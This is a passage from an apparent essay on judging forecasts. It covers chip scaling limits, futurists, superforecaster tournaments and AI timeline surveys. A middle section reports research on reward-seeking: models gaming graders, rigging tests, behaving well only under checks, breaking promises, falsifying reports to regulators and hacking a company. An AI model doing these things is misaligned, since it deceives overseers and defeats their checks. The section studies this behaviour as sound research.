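Rutherford was right about the method he had in mind. Firing protons at nuclei used far more energy than it released, because nuclei repel protons and nearly all the shots miss. But nuclei don't repel neutrons, which have no charge, and James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's laboratory the year before. Rutherford had good evidence against one method but ruled out every other method too. Saying that something can't be done is usually a much broader claim than saying it can be done in a particular way, because it has to cover methods nobody has thought of.

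### The heat limit on computer chips

A known mechanism can also warn that a trend is about to break. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why smaller transistors could run faster without making chips hotter. The power a transistor uses is roughly:

power = capacitance × voltage² × switching speed

If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its former size, capacitance and voltage also fall to 0.7 of their former values, and switching speed rises by a factor of 1.4. Each transistor then uses about half the power and half the area, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same.

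This works only while the voltage keeps falling. A transistor running on a lower voltage also needs a lower threshold for switching on, which makes it leak more current when off. Each drop of about a tenth of a volt in the threshold multiplies the leakage by about ten, and shrinking the transistor doesn't help, because the leakage depends on temperature. Once engineers can't lower the voltage further, the heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation, by the same calculation.

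The long rise in clock speeds stopped in the mid-2000s, at around 3 to 4 gigahertz. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing. This was consistent with the mechanism, which ruled out only chips that became both denser and faster at the old rate.

Ray Kurzweil expected the growth of computing performance to accelerate. Dan Luu, a programmer who graded Kurzweil's predictions strictly, objects that he looked at the shape of the curve and not at what was producing it. One data point from before silicon chips helped bend the fitted curve upwards. Luu recalls that engineers so widely expected the trend to break that lecturers discussed it with undergraduates. That is one person's memory, but the physics had been published, so anyone extending the curve could have looked it up.

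Kurzweil's answer to the objection that every technology eventually slows down was that people would invent a new one to continue the trend. That may happen, but he gave no conditions under which it wouldn't.

### Mechanisms that can do anything

Jacque Fresco's *Looking Forward* (1969) is a more extreme case. Fresco expected people to apply the scientific method to every part of life, and computers to solve nearly any problem. Luu compares these mechanisms to magic because they can solve any problem a reader thinks of. Most of Fresco's predictions are about a future that hasn't arrived, but none of those Luu could judge was accurate.

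A mechanism that can produce any result gives no reason to expect one result over another, so writers predict the result they prefer. Fresco, for example, assumed that people in the future would share his values.

Luu started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, found that all of them had predicted badly, and added some people he remembered as having done well. The good predictors, such as Steve Yegge and Microsoft's early leaders, knew their own field in depth and tended to learn from past mistakes. The poor ones applied a few big ideas to every subject, and they did badly whether or not the ideas were right. So a forecaster who is right about a mechanism can still predict badly if they don't know whether its conditions hold in the case at hand.

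The comparison is weak evidence that deep knowledge makes people accurate. Luu chose the good predictors because they had been right, and probably wouldn't have remembered an equally knowledgeable engineer who had been wrong. Wise found that experts' predictions in their own field before 1940 were no more accurate than other people's, and Rutherford was wrong about atomic power although nobody knew more about nuclei. But a reader can check whether a forecaster's claim includes the specific knowledge behind it, such as the voltage limit for chips.

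Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario used step-by-step reasoning that worked well for predicting AI abilities but failed for propaganda. He suggested to Collier that this may be because technology companies lost interest in steering political opinion.

### Easy calls and hard calls

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separate easy calls from hard calls in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It is easy to predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt and practically impossible to predict where each molecule will go. A beginner playing a top chess program can be almost certain of losing without being able to predict its moves. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is an easy call that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They consider it a hard call to say when someone will build one.

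Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone can be proved wrong, because it has a condition instead of a date. If someone builds such a system with those methods and people survive, the claim is false, whatever the year. Critics often object that an undated claim can never fail, since its supporters could still say in 2060 that the disaster is on the way. But they could say that only if nobody had met the condition by then.

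That reply is correct, but it isn't much use today because the test would come too late to inform a decision about building the system, and if the prediction came true, nobody would be left to record it. Until then, the evidence has to come from the steps in the argument that apply to existing AI.

Calling a prediction easy doesn't make it so, and Rutherford probably thought his was easy too. People are confident that ice will melt, whatever path each molecule takes, because they have seen it happen countless times. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so confidence in the book's prediction has to come from an argument that very different details would all lead to the same ending. Readers can test that argument by changing one detail at a time, such as how fast the AI improves or how many chances its developers get to correct a mistake, and asking whether the ending still follows. Many of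 the book's critics think it doesn't.

### The claim that training on a reward teaches a model to seek reward

One step in the wider argument about AI risk is specific enough to test now. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, a grader (usually an automated program) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The claim is that a model trained this way can learn to aim at the score itself instead of what its developers wanted it to measure.

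In an influential 2022 argument, Ajeya Cotra claimed that a capable model trained on many tasks would learn to do whatever earned a high reward, including deceiving the people who graded it. Her claim was testable because she also described, in appendices on the blog Cold Takes, evidence that would change her mind. For example, researchers would show that a model could recognise red, reward it for approaching red objects, and predict beforehand that it would approach purple ones instead. If such predictions came true in many different areas, reward would be a poor guide to what models learn.

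A serious counterargument, which Alex Turner made the same year, is that a model can earn reward without having any idea of reward. In a well-known example, an AI playing a boat-racing game circled collecting points and never finished the race. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) calls this reward-hacking, which means earning reward through actions the designers didn't intend. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what will earn reward and acting on the answer.

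A reward-seeking model may behave as well as an honest one when it expects to be checked. In one of Meinke's examples, a model notices that it could rig the tests of its own code, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and does the work properly. Good behavior under supervision and high scores on ordinary safety tests therefore have likelihood ratios close to 1, so they do little to distinguish a reward-seeking model from an honest one.

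### How to tell the two apart

Researchers can test whether a model seeks reward by changing what it believes about its grader and seeing whether its behaviour changes too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader favoured a compact way of building a list in Python, while users preferred a longer one. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each set of beliefs took around 9,200 documents, half about the grader and half about the users.

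Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers compared how often each used the compact style:

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers it − rate when the users prefer it

The gap should be negative if the model serves its users and positive if it serves its grader. The researchers also put the grader in conflict with OpenAI's leadership and with a fictional European law, and repeated the test with two other coding style choices. None of the styles is right or wrong, so the model has little other reason to switch.

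Two features of this design respond to earlier problems. Telling a model in the prompt what its grader wants doesn't work well, because capable models suspect a test. GPT-5.5, for example, recognised one such prompt as a test and followed the users' preference. Documents about only one party don't work either. A model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required the compact style, concluded that the leadership must agree, and adopted it.

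Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose motives they had chosen. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, each sided with the party it had learned to please. They also tested a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. Its grader gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, reports that a second cheating model changed much less and that Redwood had already judged that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

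### What happened during o3's training

The main experiment used snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from one training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against the leadership, or either of them against the law, so training hadn't just made the model more responsive to instructions from anyone.

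The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
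| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so believing that the grader rewarded dishonesty didn't make it more dishonest. The 9% is more striking, because the model became honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though its documents also portrayed OpenAI's leadership as wanting the task done at any cost. The effect also appeared in a second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator.

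The late snapshot's gap is strong evidence that its behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader. It is less certain that this dependence increased during training. The early snapshot may have been just as inclined to follow the grader's preferences but learned less from the documents, and the researchers found that models often failed to recall the new beliefs in some settings. They also can't rule out that some unnoticed difference in the documents made the grader's preferences more persuasive.

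Other kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. In tests of two o3 snapshots, the models reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that reducing the influence of Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This result comes from a different company and method, so it adds more than another test of o3 would.

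### A replication that found nothing

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026), a participant in a training course, repeated the test on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published snapshots from before and after RL on tasks with checkable answers.

How much this matters depends on the claim. One good example is enough to show that training on a reward can teach a model to seek reward, and o3 may well be that example. Olmo counts as evidence on whether such training usually has this effect, because that is a claim about models in general.

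Suppose a reader initially gives the general claim a 30% chance. The reader thinks the o3 result was 80% likely if the claim is true and 20% likely if it is false, a ratio of 4, which raises the 30% to 63%. The effect might be hard to detect in Olmo, so the reader gives a positive result there a 60% chance if the claim is true and 10% if it is false. The negative result was therefore 40% likely if the claim is true and 90% likely if it is false, a ratio of 0.44, which lowers the 63% to 43%. These inputs are invented, but most plausible ones would leave the general claim more likely than before the two studies and still far from settled.

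Meinke, a co-author of the o3 study, is more confident, writing that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. He cites an incident in which models hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. He argues that training had surely never rewarded that particular act, so the models must have worked out for themselves that it would lead to a high score. But a model that had only learned never to give up on a task might have done the same thing, so the incident alone is fairly weak evidence of reward-seeking.

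### Predicting which habits will spread

A good claim about a mechanism should also include a rough estimate of the effect's size, and until recently this one didn't. Researchers have begun to estimate it with equations from evolutionary biology. These describe how a trait spreads if the organisms that have it leave more offspring, much as a habit spreads in reinforcement learning if the attempts that contain it score better than the others.

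The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the AI model Beam, uses an equation of this kind. The equation's inputs are how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning begins and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. The logarithm of the behaviour's odds of appearing then grows in proportion to that reward advantage.

An invented example shows how reward-seeking could overtake narrower habits even if it starts out very rare. Suppose a habit's log-odds rise by 0.005 in each training step where it is rewarded. A narrow trick that starts in 1% of attempts will appear in half of them after about 920 steps. Reward-seeking that starts in one in a million attempts will take about 2,760 steps, only three times as many, although it began 10,000 times rarer. With only one kind of task, the trick therefore becomes common first. With ten kinds of task, each with its own trick,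 every trick is rewarded in only a tenth of the steps and takes about 9,200, while reward-seeking is rewarded in all of them and still takes about 2,760.

*Physics of RL* reached the same conclusion with a more careful toy model. Enough variety in the training could make reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it was at the start. This is a conditional prediction, and it could turn out to be false.

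The equation has done well in a test. Beam's developers fitted its one constant on a single training run and used it to predict the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79, a better result than that of a simpler forecast based on the highest reward the model could reach in repeated attempts. Using only measurements from before training, they also predicted whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. Reward turned out to be a good guide to what the model learned, which is close to the opposite of Cotra's purple objects. But predicting how particular behaviours change is easier than predicting that a model will start reasoning about its grader.

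A habit can also spread without causing high scores. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracked features inside a model as it learned to solve school mathematics problems. The direction in which a feature changed was associated with whether it initially occurred with high or low reward, though the size of the change varied between features. The study found that the Price equation, which separates the effect of selection from other causes of change, accurately accounted for these changes. In biology that equation is true by definition, so a good fit mainly shows that the researchers measured its terms correctly.

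Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* on 3 December 2026. In it, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research present Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. They tested it on several RL training set-ups. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

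### What nobody has tested yet

The o3 snapshots can't test that last prediction. They come from one run and differ in amount of training, so they don't isolate the effect of variety. A direct test would train copies of one model with equal computing power, some on a single kind of task and some on many, and measure the grader gap in each. If the gap were no larger after varied training, that would be evidence against the prediction. The same experiment might explain the Olmo result, if Olmo's training was narrower or shorter than o3's.

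The published test of o3 also provides little evidence about the models people use, which go through safety training afterwards. It covers coding and two tests of honesty, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

The test also can't show whether a model with a large grader gap has approval as its final goal or seeks it only to avoid being modified before it can pursue some other goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motives that would do equally well in training, with no special reason to expect it over the others. It also suggests that none of these motives is certain to arise, partly because developers can adjust their training prompts so that well-intentioned models score nearly as well.

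The most important gap is that the experiments changed what the model believed its grader wanted but didn't remove the grader. The worry is that a reward-seeker behaves well while someone is checking and badly when nobody is. A model that follows its grader's wishes might do something harmful when left alone, or it might carry on with its usual habits.

### Why the old forecasting studies can't settle this

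The scored collections of old forecasts are almost no help in judging claims about mechanisms. Most could score only forecasts that gave a year, and Mullins left out causal forecasts as unverifiable. Even when a dated forecast relied on a mechanism, its score doesn't separate the mechanism from the other conditions the forecast depended on. Digging with nuclear explosives was among the worst-rated forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list. It failed because people didn't want radioactive canals, although the mechanism worked. In 1962 a US test in Nevada had blown a crater nearly 400 metres wide.

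Readers therefore tend to rely on famous cases, which are a badly biased sample. People tell the story of Szilard because he was right and Rutherford was wrong, but seldom hear about inventors whose mechanisms failed after an eminent physicist had dismissed them. Few people who admire Szilard's idea of a chain reaction remember that he also tried indium, which didn't work.

Cases like Szilard's leave out the ideas that experts dismissed and that turned out to be wrong, and counting those changes the lesson. Suppose experts dismiss 20% of the ideas that turn out to be right and 90% of those that turn out to be wrong. Dismissal then has a likelihood ratio of 0.22, so it lowers an idea's chance of being right from 10% to about 2%. With these invented figures, an expert's scorn would still be a good reason for doubt, even though people could remember plenty of cases like Szilard's.

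A fairer study would collect mechanism claims from a source chosen before anyone knew the outcomes, such as every paper from one year of a conference. For each claim, graders would record whether its conditions arose, whether the effect followed and whether it was about the predicted size. Claims whose conditions never arose would count as untested rather than failed. The 2022 arguments about what RL teaches AI models would make a good sample, because people on both sides wrote them down before anyone could measure a grader gap.

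## How far to trust superforecasters and expert tournaments

Few readers have time to rebuild a trend or test a mechanism, so they often judge a forecast by who made it. They can check the forecaster's past accuracy, but forecasters build good records on questions that resolve quickly, and many of the most important forecasts are about events decades away.

### From *Expert Political Judgment* to the superforecasters

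In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, which made it unclear what made them experts (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He spent about two decades collecting experts' probabilities for political and economic events, then published the results in the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

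The experts answered questions both inside and outside their own fields, mostly about the next one, three or five years. On questions in their own fields, they struggled to beat well-educated people from other fields. They also had trouble beating the base rates for leadership changes, policy changes and economic indicators.

People often exaggerate these findings by claiming the book showed that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, or that forecasting beyond five years is futile. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that it showed neither, and that it had no data on forecasting beyond five years.

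Tetlock later co-led the Good Judgment Project, a team in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for geopolitical events, usually less than about a year ahead, and revised them as news came in. Each year, the project named the most accurate 2% or so "superforecasters". Most of today's superforecasters qualified this way, and others qualified through Good Judgment Open, a public website.

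Murphy and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which the top-scoring forecasters stayed ahead for several years. This is good evidence of skill, because forecasters who had won by luck would have dropped back to average the next year. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that training forecasters improved accuracy by 8–12% and selecting superforecasters improved it by 25–40%, but both figures come from short-range questions.

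### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

Tetlock had also asked some much longer-range questions, which became fully checkable in 2022. Thirteen people estimated in 1988 how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years, with at least one verifiable test explosion. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a slightly different list. They also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation.

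The table gives Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts. Specialists are people who had worked or written on the topic.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| How often the event happened | 12% | 23% |
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Stating the true base rate every time | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Stating "no change" every time | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The nuclear specialists had a skill score of about 0.5 against the base rate, which is impressive because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known that rate. Specialists and generalists both scored only about 0.1 on borders.

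In forecasts looking 25 years ahead, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to the rest. The other forecasters gave 52% and 13%, so the specialists didn't succeed by giving every country a higher probability. One participant wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

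A likely reason for the difference between the topics is that the engineering of a bomb is much better understood than the politics of border changes. The specialists were also predicting who would build a device that already existed, which is probably easier than predicting an invention.

The study's main weakness is that only three countries changed status. The statistical tests use 126 combinations of country, survey year and horizon, but many of these describe the same country, so there are far fewer independent observations. Tetlock and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and admit that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. Still, the study refutes the claim that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead.

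### Adding up yearly risk

A long-range forecast can also go wrong through bad arithmetic. If an event has the same chance f of happening each year, independently of other years, its chance of happening at least once in T years is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 63.4% chance of happening at least once in a century. Some people add the yearly chances and get 100%. Others average them, or stay close to their first number, and get about 1%. Adding is nearly accurate while the total is small, since ten years at 1% come to 9.6% instead of 10%, but the error grows as the total rises.

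Tetlock and colleagues compared people's 10-year and 25-year answers with what the formula implied from their 5-year answers. The answers differed from the formula by an average of 8 percentage points, and from simple addition by an average of 10. People whose 5-year estimates were 10% or more usually raised their later estimates too little.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The table compares the group's average estimates with the values the formula gives if the average 10-year risk stayed constant.

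| Within | Nuclear specialists | Formula | Other forecasters | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | – | 13% | – |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The specialists' averages fit a constant risk well, but the non-specialists' averages rise far too slowly to fit one. Part of that gap may come from disagreement among the non-specialists rather than from mistakes. Suppose half of a group believes the risk is 0.2% a year and the other half believes it is 1.8%. Their average is 1%, for which the formula gives 63% over a century. But one half should say 18% and the other 84%, so the group's average for the century should be 51%. The non-specialists disagreed much more than the specialists did, so their average should fall short of the formula even if they had all used it correctly.

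The same applies to one person who is unsure which rate is right. For a new technology, the yearly chance of success is also seldom constant, because progress in one year can make success more likely in the next.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test of superforecasters on technology began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some of them superforecasters and the others specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

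By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
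| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. The forecasts score as follows, with a 50% forecast for comparison.

| Forecaster | Probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.77 |
| Experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.45 |
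| Someone who had no idea | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Both groups did very badly. The experts gave the result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, although the two groups' Brier scores were similar. If this were the only evidence, a reader who started out undecided about which group understood AI mathematics better should now be about 79% confident that it was the experts.

The four results together provide little more evidence than one would, because they all reflect one surprise, the speed at which language models improved. Multiplying their ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that would count the same surprise four times.

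Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much.

The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both fields, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Cautious forecasters will do better when progress is slower than people expect, and an overall score can't be used to predict whether that will be true of the next field.

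Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical individual superforecaster or expert beat neither a forecast of "no change" nor a simple continuation of the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. "No change" would have been a terrible forecast for the AI scores, so this result depends heavily on the mix of questions. Still, anyone who pays for expert forecasts should check the trend line first.

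### What averaging can and can't fix

The median of all forecasts in the tournament was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts. There was weak evidence that the medians beat a forecast of no change, but no evidence that they beat extrapolating the trend.

The benefit is easiest to see with a plain average, for which the arithmetic is exact:

Brier score of the average forecast = average of the individual Brier scores − variance of the forecasts

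Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 10%, 30% and 50%. If it doesn't happen, their squared errors average 0.117, while their average forecast of 30% has a squared error of 0.09. If it does happen, the figures are 0.517 and 0.49. Averaging the forecasts reduces the error by 0.027 in both cases, but the average forecast is still badly wrong when the event happens.

Averaging therefore removes mistakes that differ from person to person but leaves the ones people share. It couldn't have corrected the Olympiad forecasts, because nearly everyone's were too low. A median also ignores how far out the extreme forecasts are, and sometimes those are right.

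In the 25-year study, averaging helped most at the longest horizon, perhaps because guesses contained the most random error there. Each extra forecaster helped less than the one before. Whose forecasts go into the average also matters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a Metaculus contest between AI systems and professional forecasters. A team of the ten best AI systems almost tied with the professionals, at −0.26 points per question, while a team of all 274 systems scored −12.08.

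### The 2025 AI Digest survey

The tournament's participants forecast three years of AI progress, starting just before ChatGPT's release. The website AI Digest ran a narrower test around the end of 2024, asking 421 people to forecast AI progress over the following year. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

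Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. The last column shows how much of the actual rise the forecasters expected.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result | Share of the rise expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
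| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |

This is a good record on benchmarks for a year in which scores changed so much, though the Cybench forecast was clearly wrong. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend, and many thought companies would hesitate to publish high hacking scores.

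The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3's score was far above the previous best. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Pooling the two groups gave almost exactly the right answer.

The revenue forecast started from OpenAI's August 2024 revenue, which was already out of date. The true total at the end of the year was closer to $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the right starting point. The outdated figure therefore accounts for roughly two-fifths of the miss, and the rest is because revenue grew almost fivefold instead of 3.4 times.

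Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, although three questions are too few to prove much. Respondents also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

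Many respondents also gave 80% ranges. The result fell within 87% of these ranges for SWE-bench Verified but only 58% for revenue. The average across all seven numerical questions was 77%, close to the 80% that good calibration would produce. But hundreds of people were forecasting the same seven outcomes, so one unusual year could have made them all look well or badly calibrated.

AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026 with questions on benchmarks, revenue, how much AI speeds up work, and public opinion. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, entries closed on 25 January. The year isn't over, so there are no final scores yet.

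### Whether the record carries over to AI

Superforecasters kept underestimating AI after 2022. Todd scored several groups' forecasts for the 18 months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Superforecasters on the LEAP panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that by July. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd's own forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was well above every group's average. The best model had reached 53% a year before that deadline.

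Moving superforecasters' AI dates earlier to correct for the errors of 2022 could overcorrect, because superforecasters may have already adjusted their forecasts. In 2022, experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did. In spring 2026, the median superforecaster on the panel expected AI to do eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the median expert said 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

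Skill at forecasting AI may not help much with forecasting its consequences either. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people built their reputations by extending curves of AI ability, while the future of AI increasingly depends on politics, the economy and culture. The AI Digest results fit this argument, since the people who did well on benchmarks misjudged revenue and public opinion. If Nardo is right, superforecasters should become more useful, because many of the new questions (such as whether the United States and China will negotiate) resemble the ones on which they earned their title. That advantage would apply to forecasts for the next year or so, but not to forecasts for the next twenty years.

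Readers may soon get such short-range forecasts from AI instead. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models had probably caught up with superforecasters on its test. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024. In the Metaculus contest, the professionals' small lead could easily have been chance. Whether or not AI systems have caught up, they have shown their accuracy on the same kind of question as the human forecasters did. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says researchers still need to learn how far the systems' accuracy falls on other kinds, such as conditional forecasts.

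### Why the record can't settle long-run risk

The tournament's experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6% on average, and the superforecasters put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%, according to Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

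The people who did best on the 38 short-run questions did not agree about these risks. The correlations between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk were all close to zero. Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts for 2025 as those who expected it later.

A low probability for a disaster also looks accurate as long as the disaster doesn't happen. In the 1997 study, the nuclear specialists scored better than the others on nuclear war because they had thought it less likely and none happened. If one had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. The absence of a war doesn't show whether the specialists were right about the risk or the world was lucky.

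The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. It reports that the concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the topic and looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might reduce their disagreement. Karger puts the initial gap at about 25 percentage points and says participants expected the best such question to narrow it by only about one point.

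Their disagreement was largely about timing. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI, not far below the concerned group's 40%. (That covers more than extinction, including the loss of half the population combined with a large fall in wellbeing.)

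Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to questions about long-run risks, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find. The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030 and will show whether people who forecast well over eight years view the longer-run risks differently from others. Until then, a superforecaster's record is a good reason to take their probability for next year's election seriously, but no reason to prefer a 1% probability of extinction by 2100 to a 6% one. Readers can choose between those estimates only by examining the arguments for them.

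## Reading surveys about when advanced AI will arrive

Surveys of AI researchers record the researchers' expectations but, unlike forecasting tournaments, don't measure how accurate their forecasts have been. News reports usually reduce the results to a single year, which depends heavily on the wording of the question and the method used to calculate a date from the answers.

### How thousands of answers become one year

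The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, which questioned people who had published at two machine learning conferences in 2015. AI Impacts ran a second survey in 2022 with almost the same questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third, which was held in October 2023 and covered six conferences and journals.

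Respondents to the main question estimate when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The estimate is of feasibility, whether or not anyone adopts the machines. Other respondents answer a similar question about automating every occupation.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
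| 10% chance, all tasks | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance, all tasks | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance, all occupations | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance, all occupations | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Each person supplies three points, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. The researchers fit a smooth curve to the three points, average everyone's curves, and publish the year in which the average reaches 50%.

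The published year is when the average of the researchers' probabilities reaches 50%, which isn't the year a typical researcher would name. Suppose three people give machines an 80%, a 70% and a 0% chance of doing every task by 2050. The average is 50%, so the published year is 2050, although two of the three think it will probably happen sooner. People who answer "never" also make the published year later, because the survey organisers record their answer as 100 million years. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves both require judgement calls.

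### Who answers

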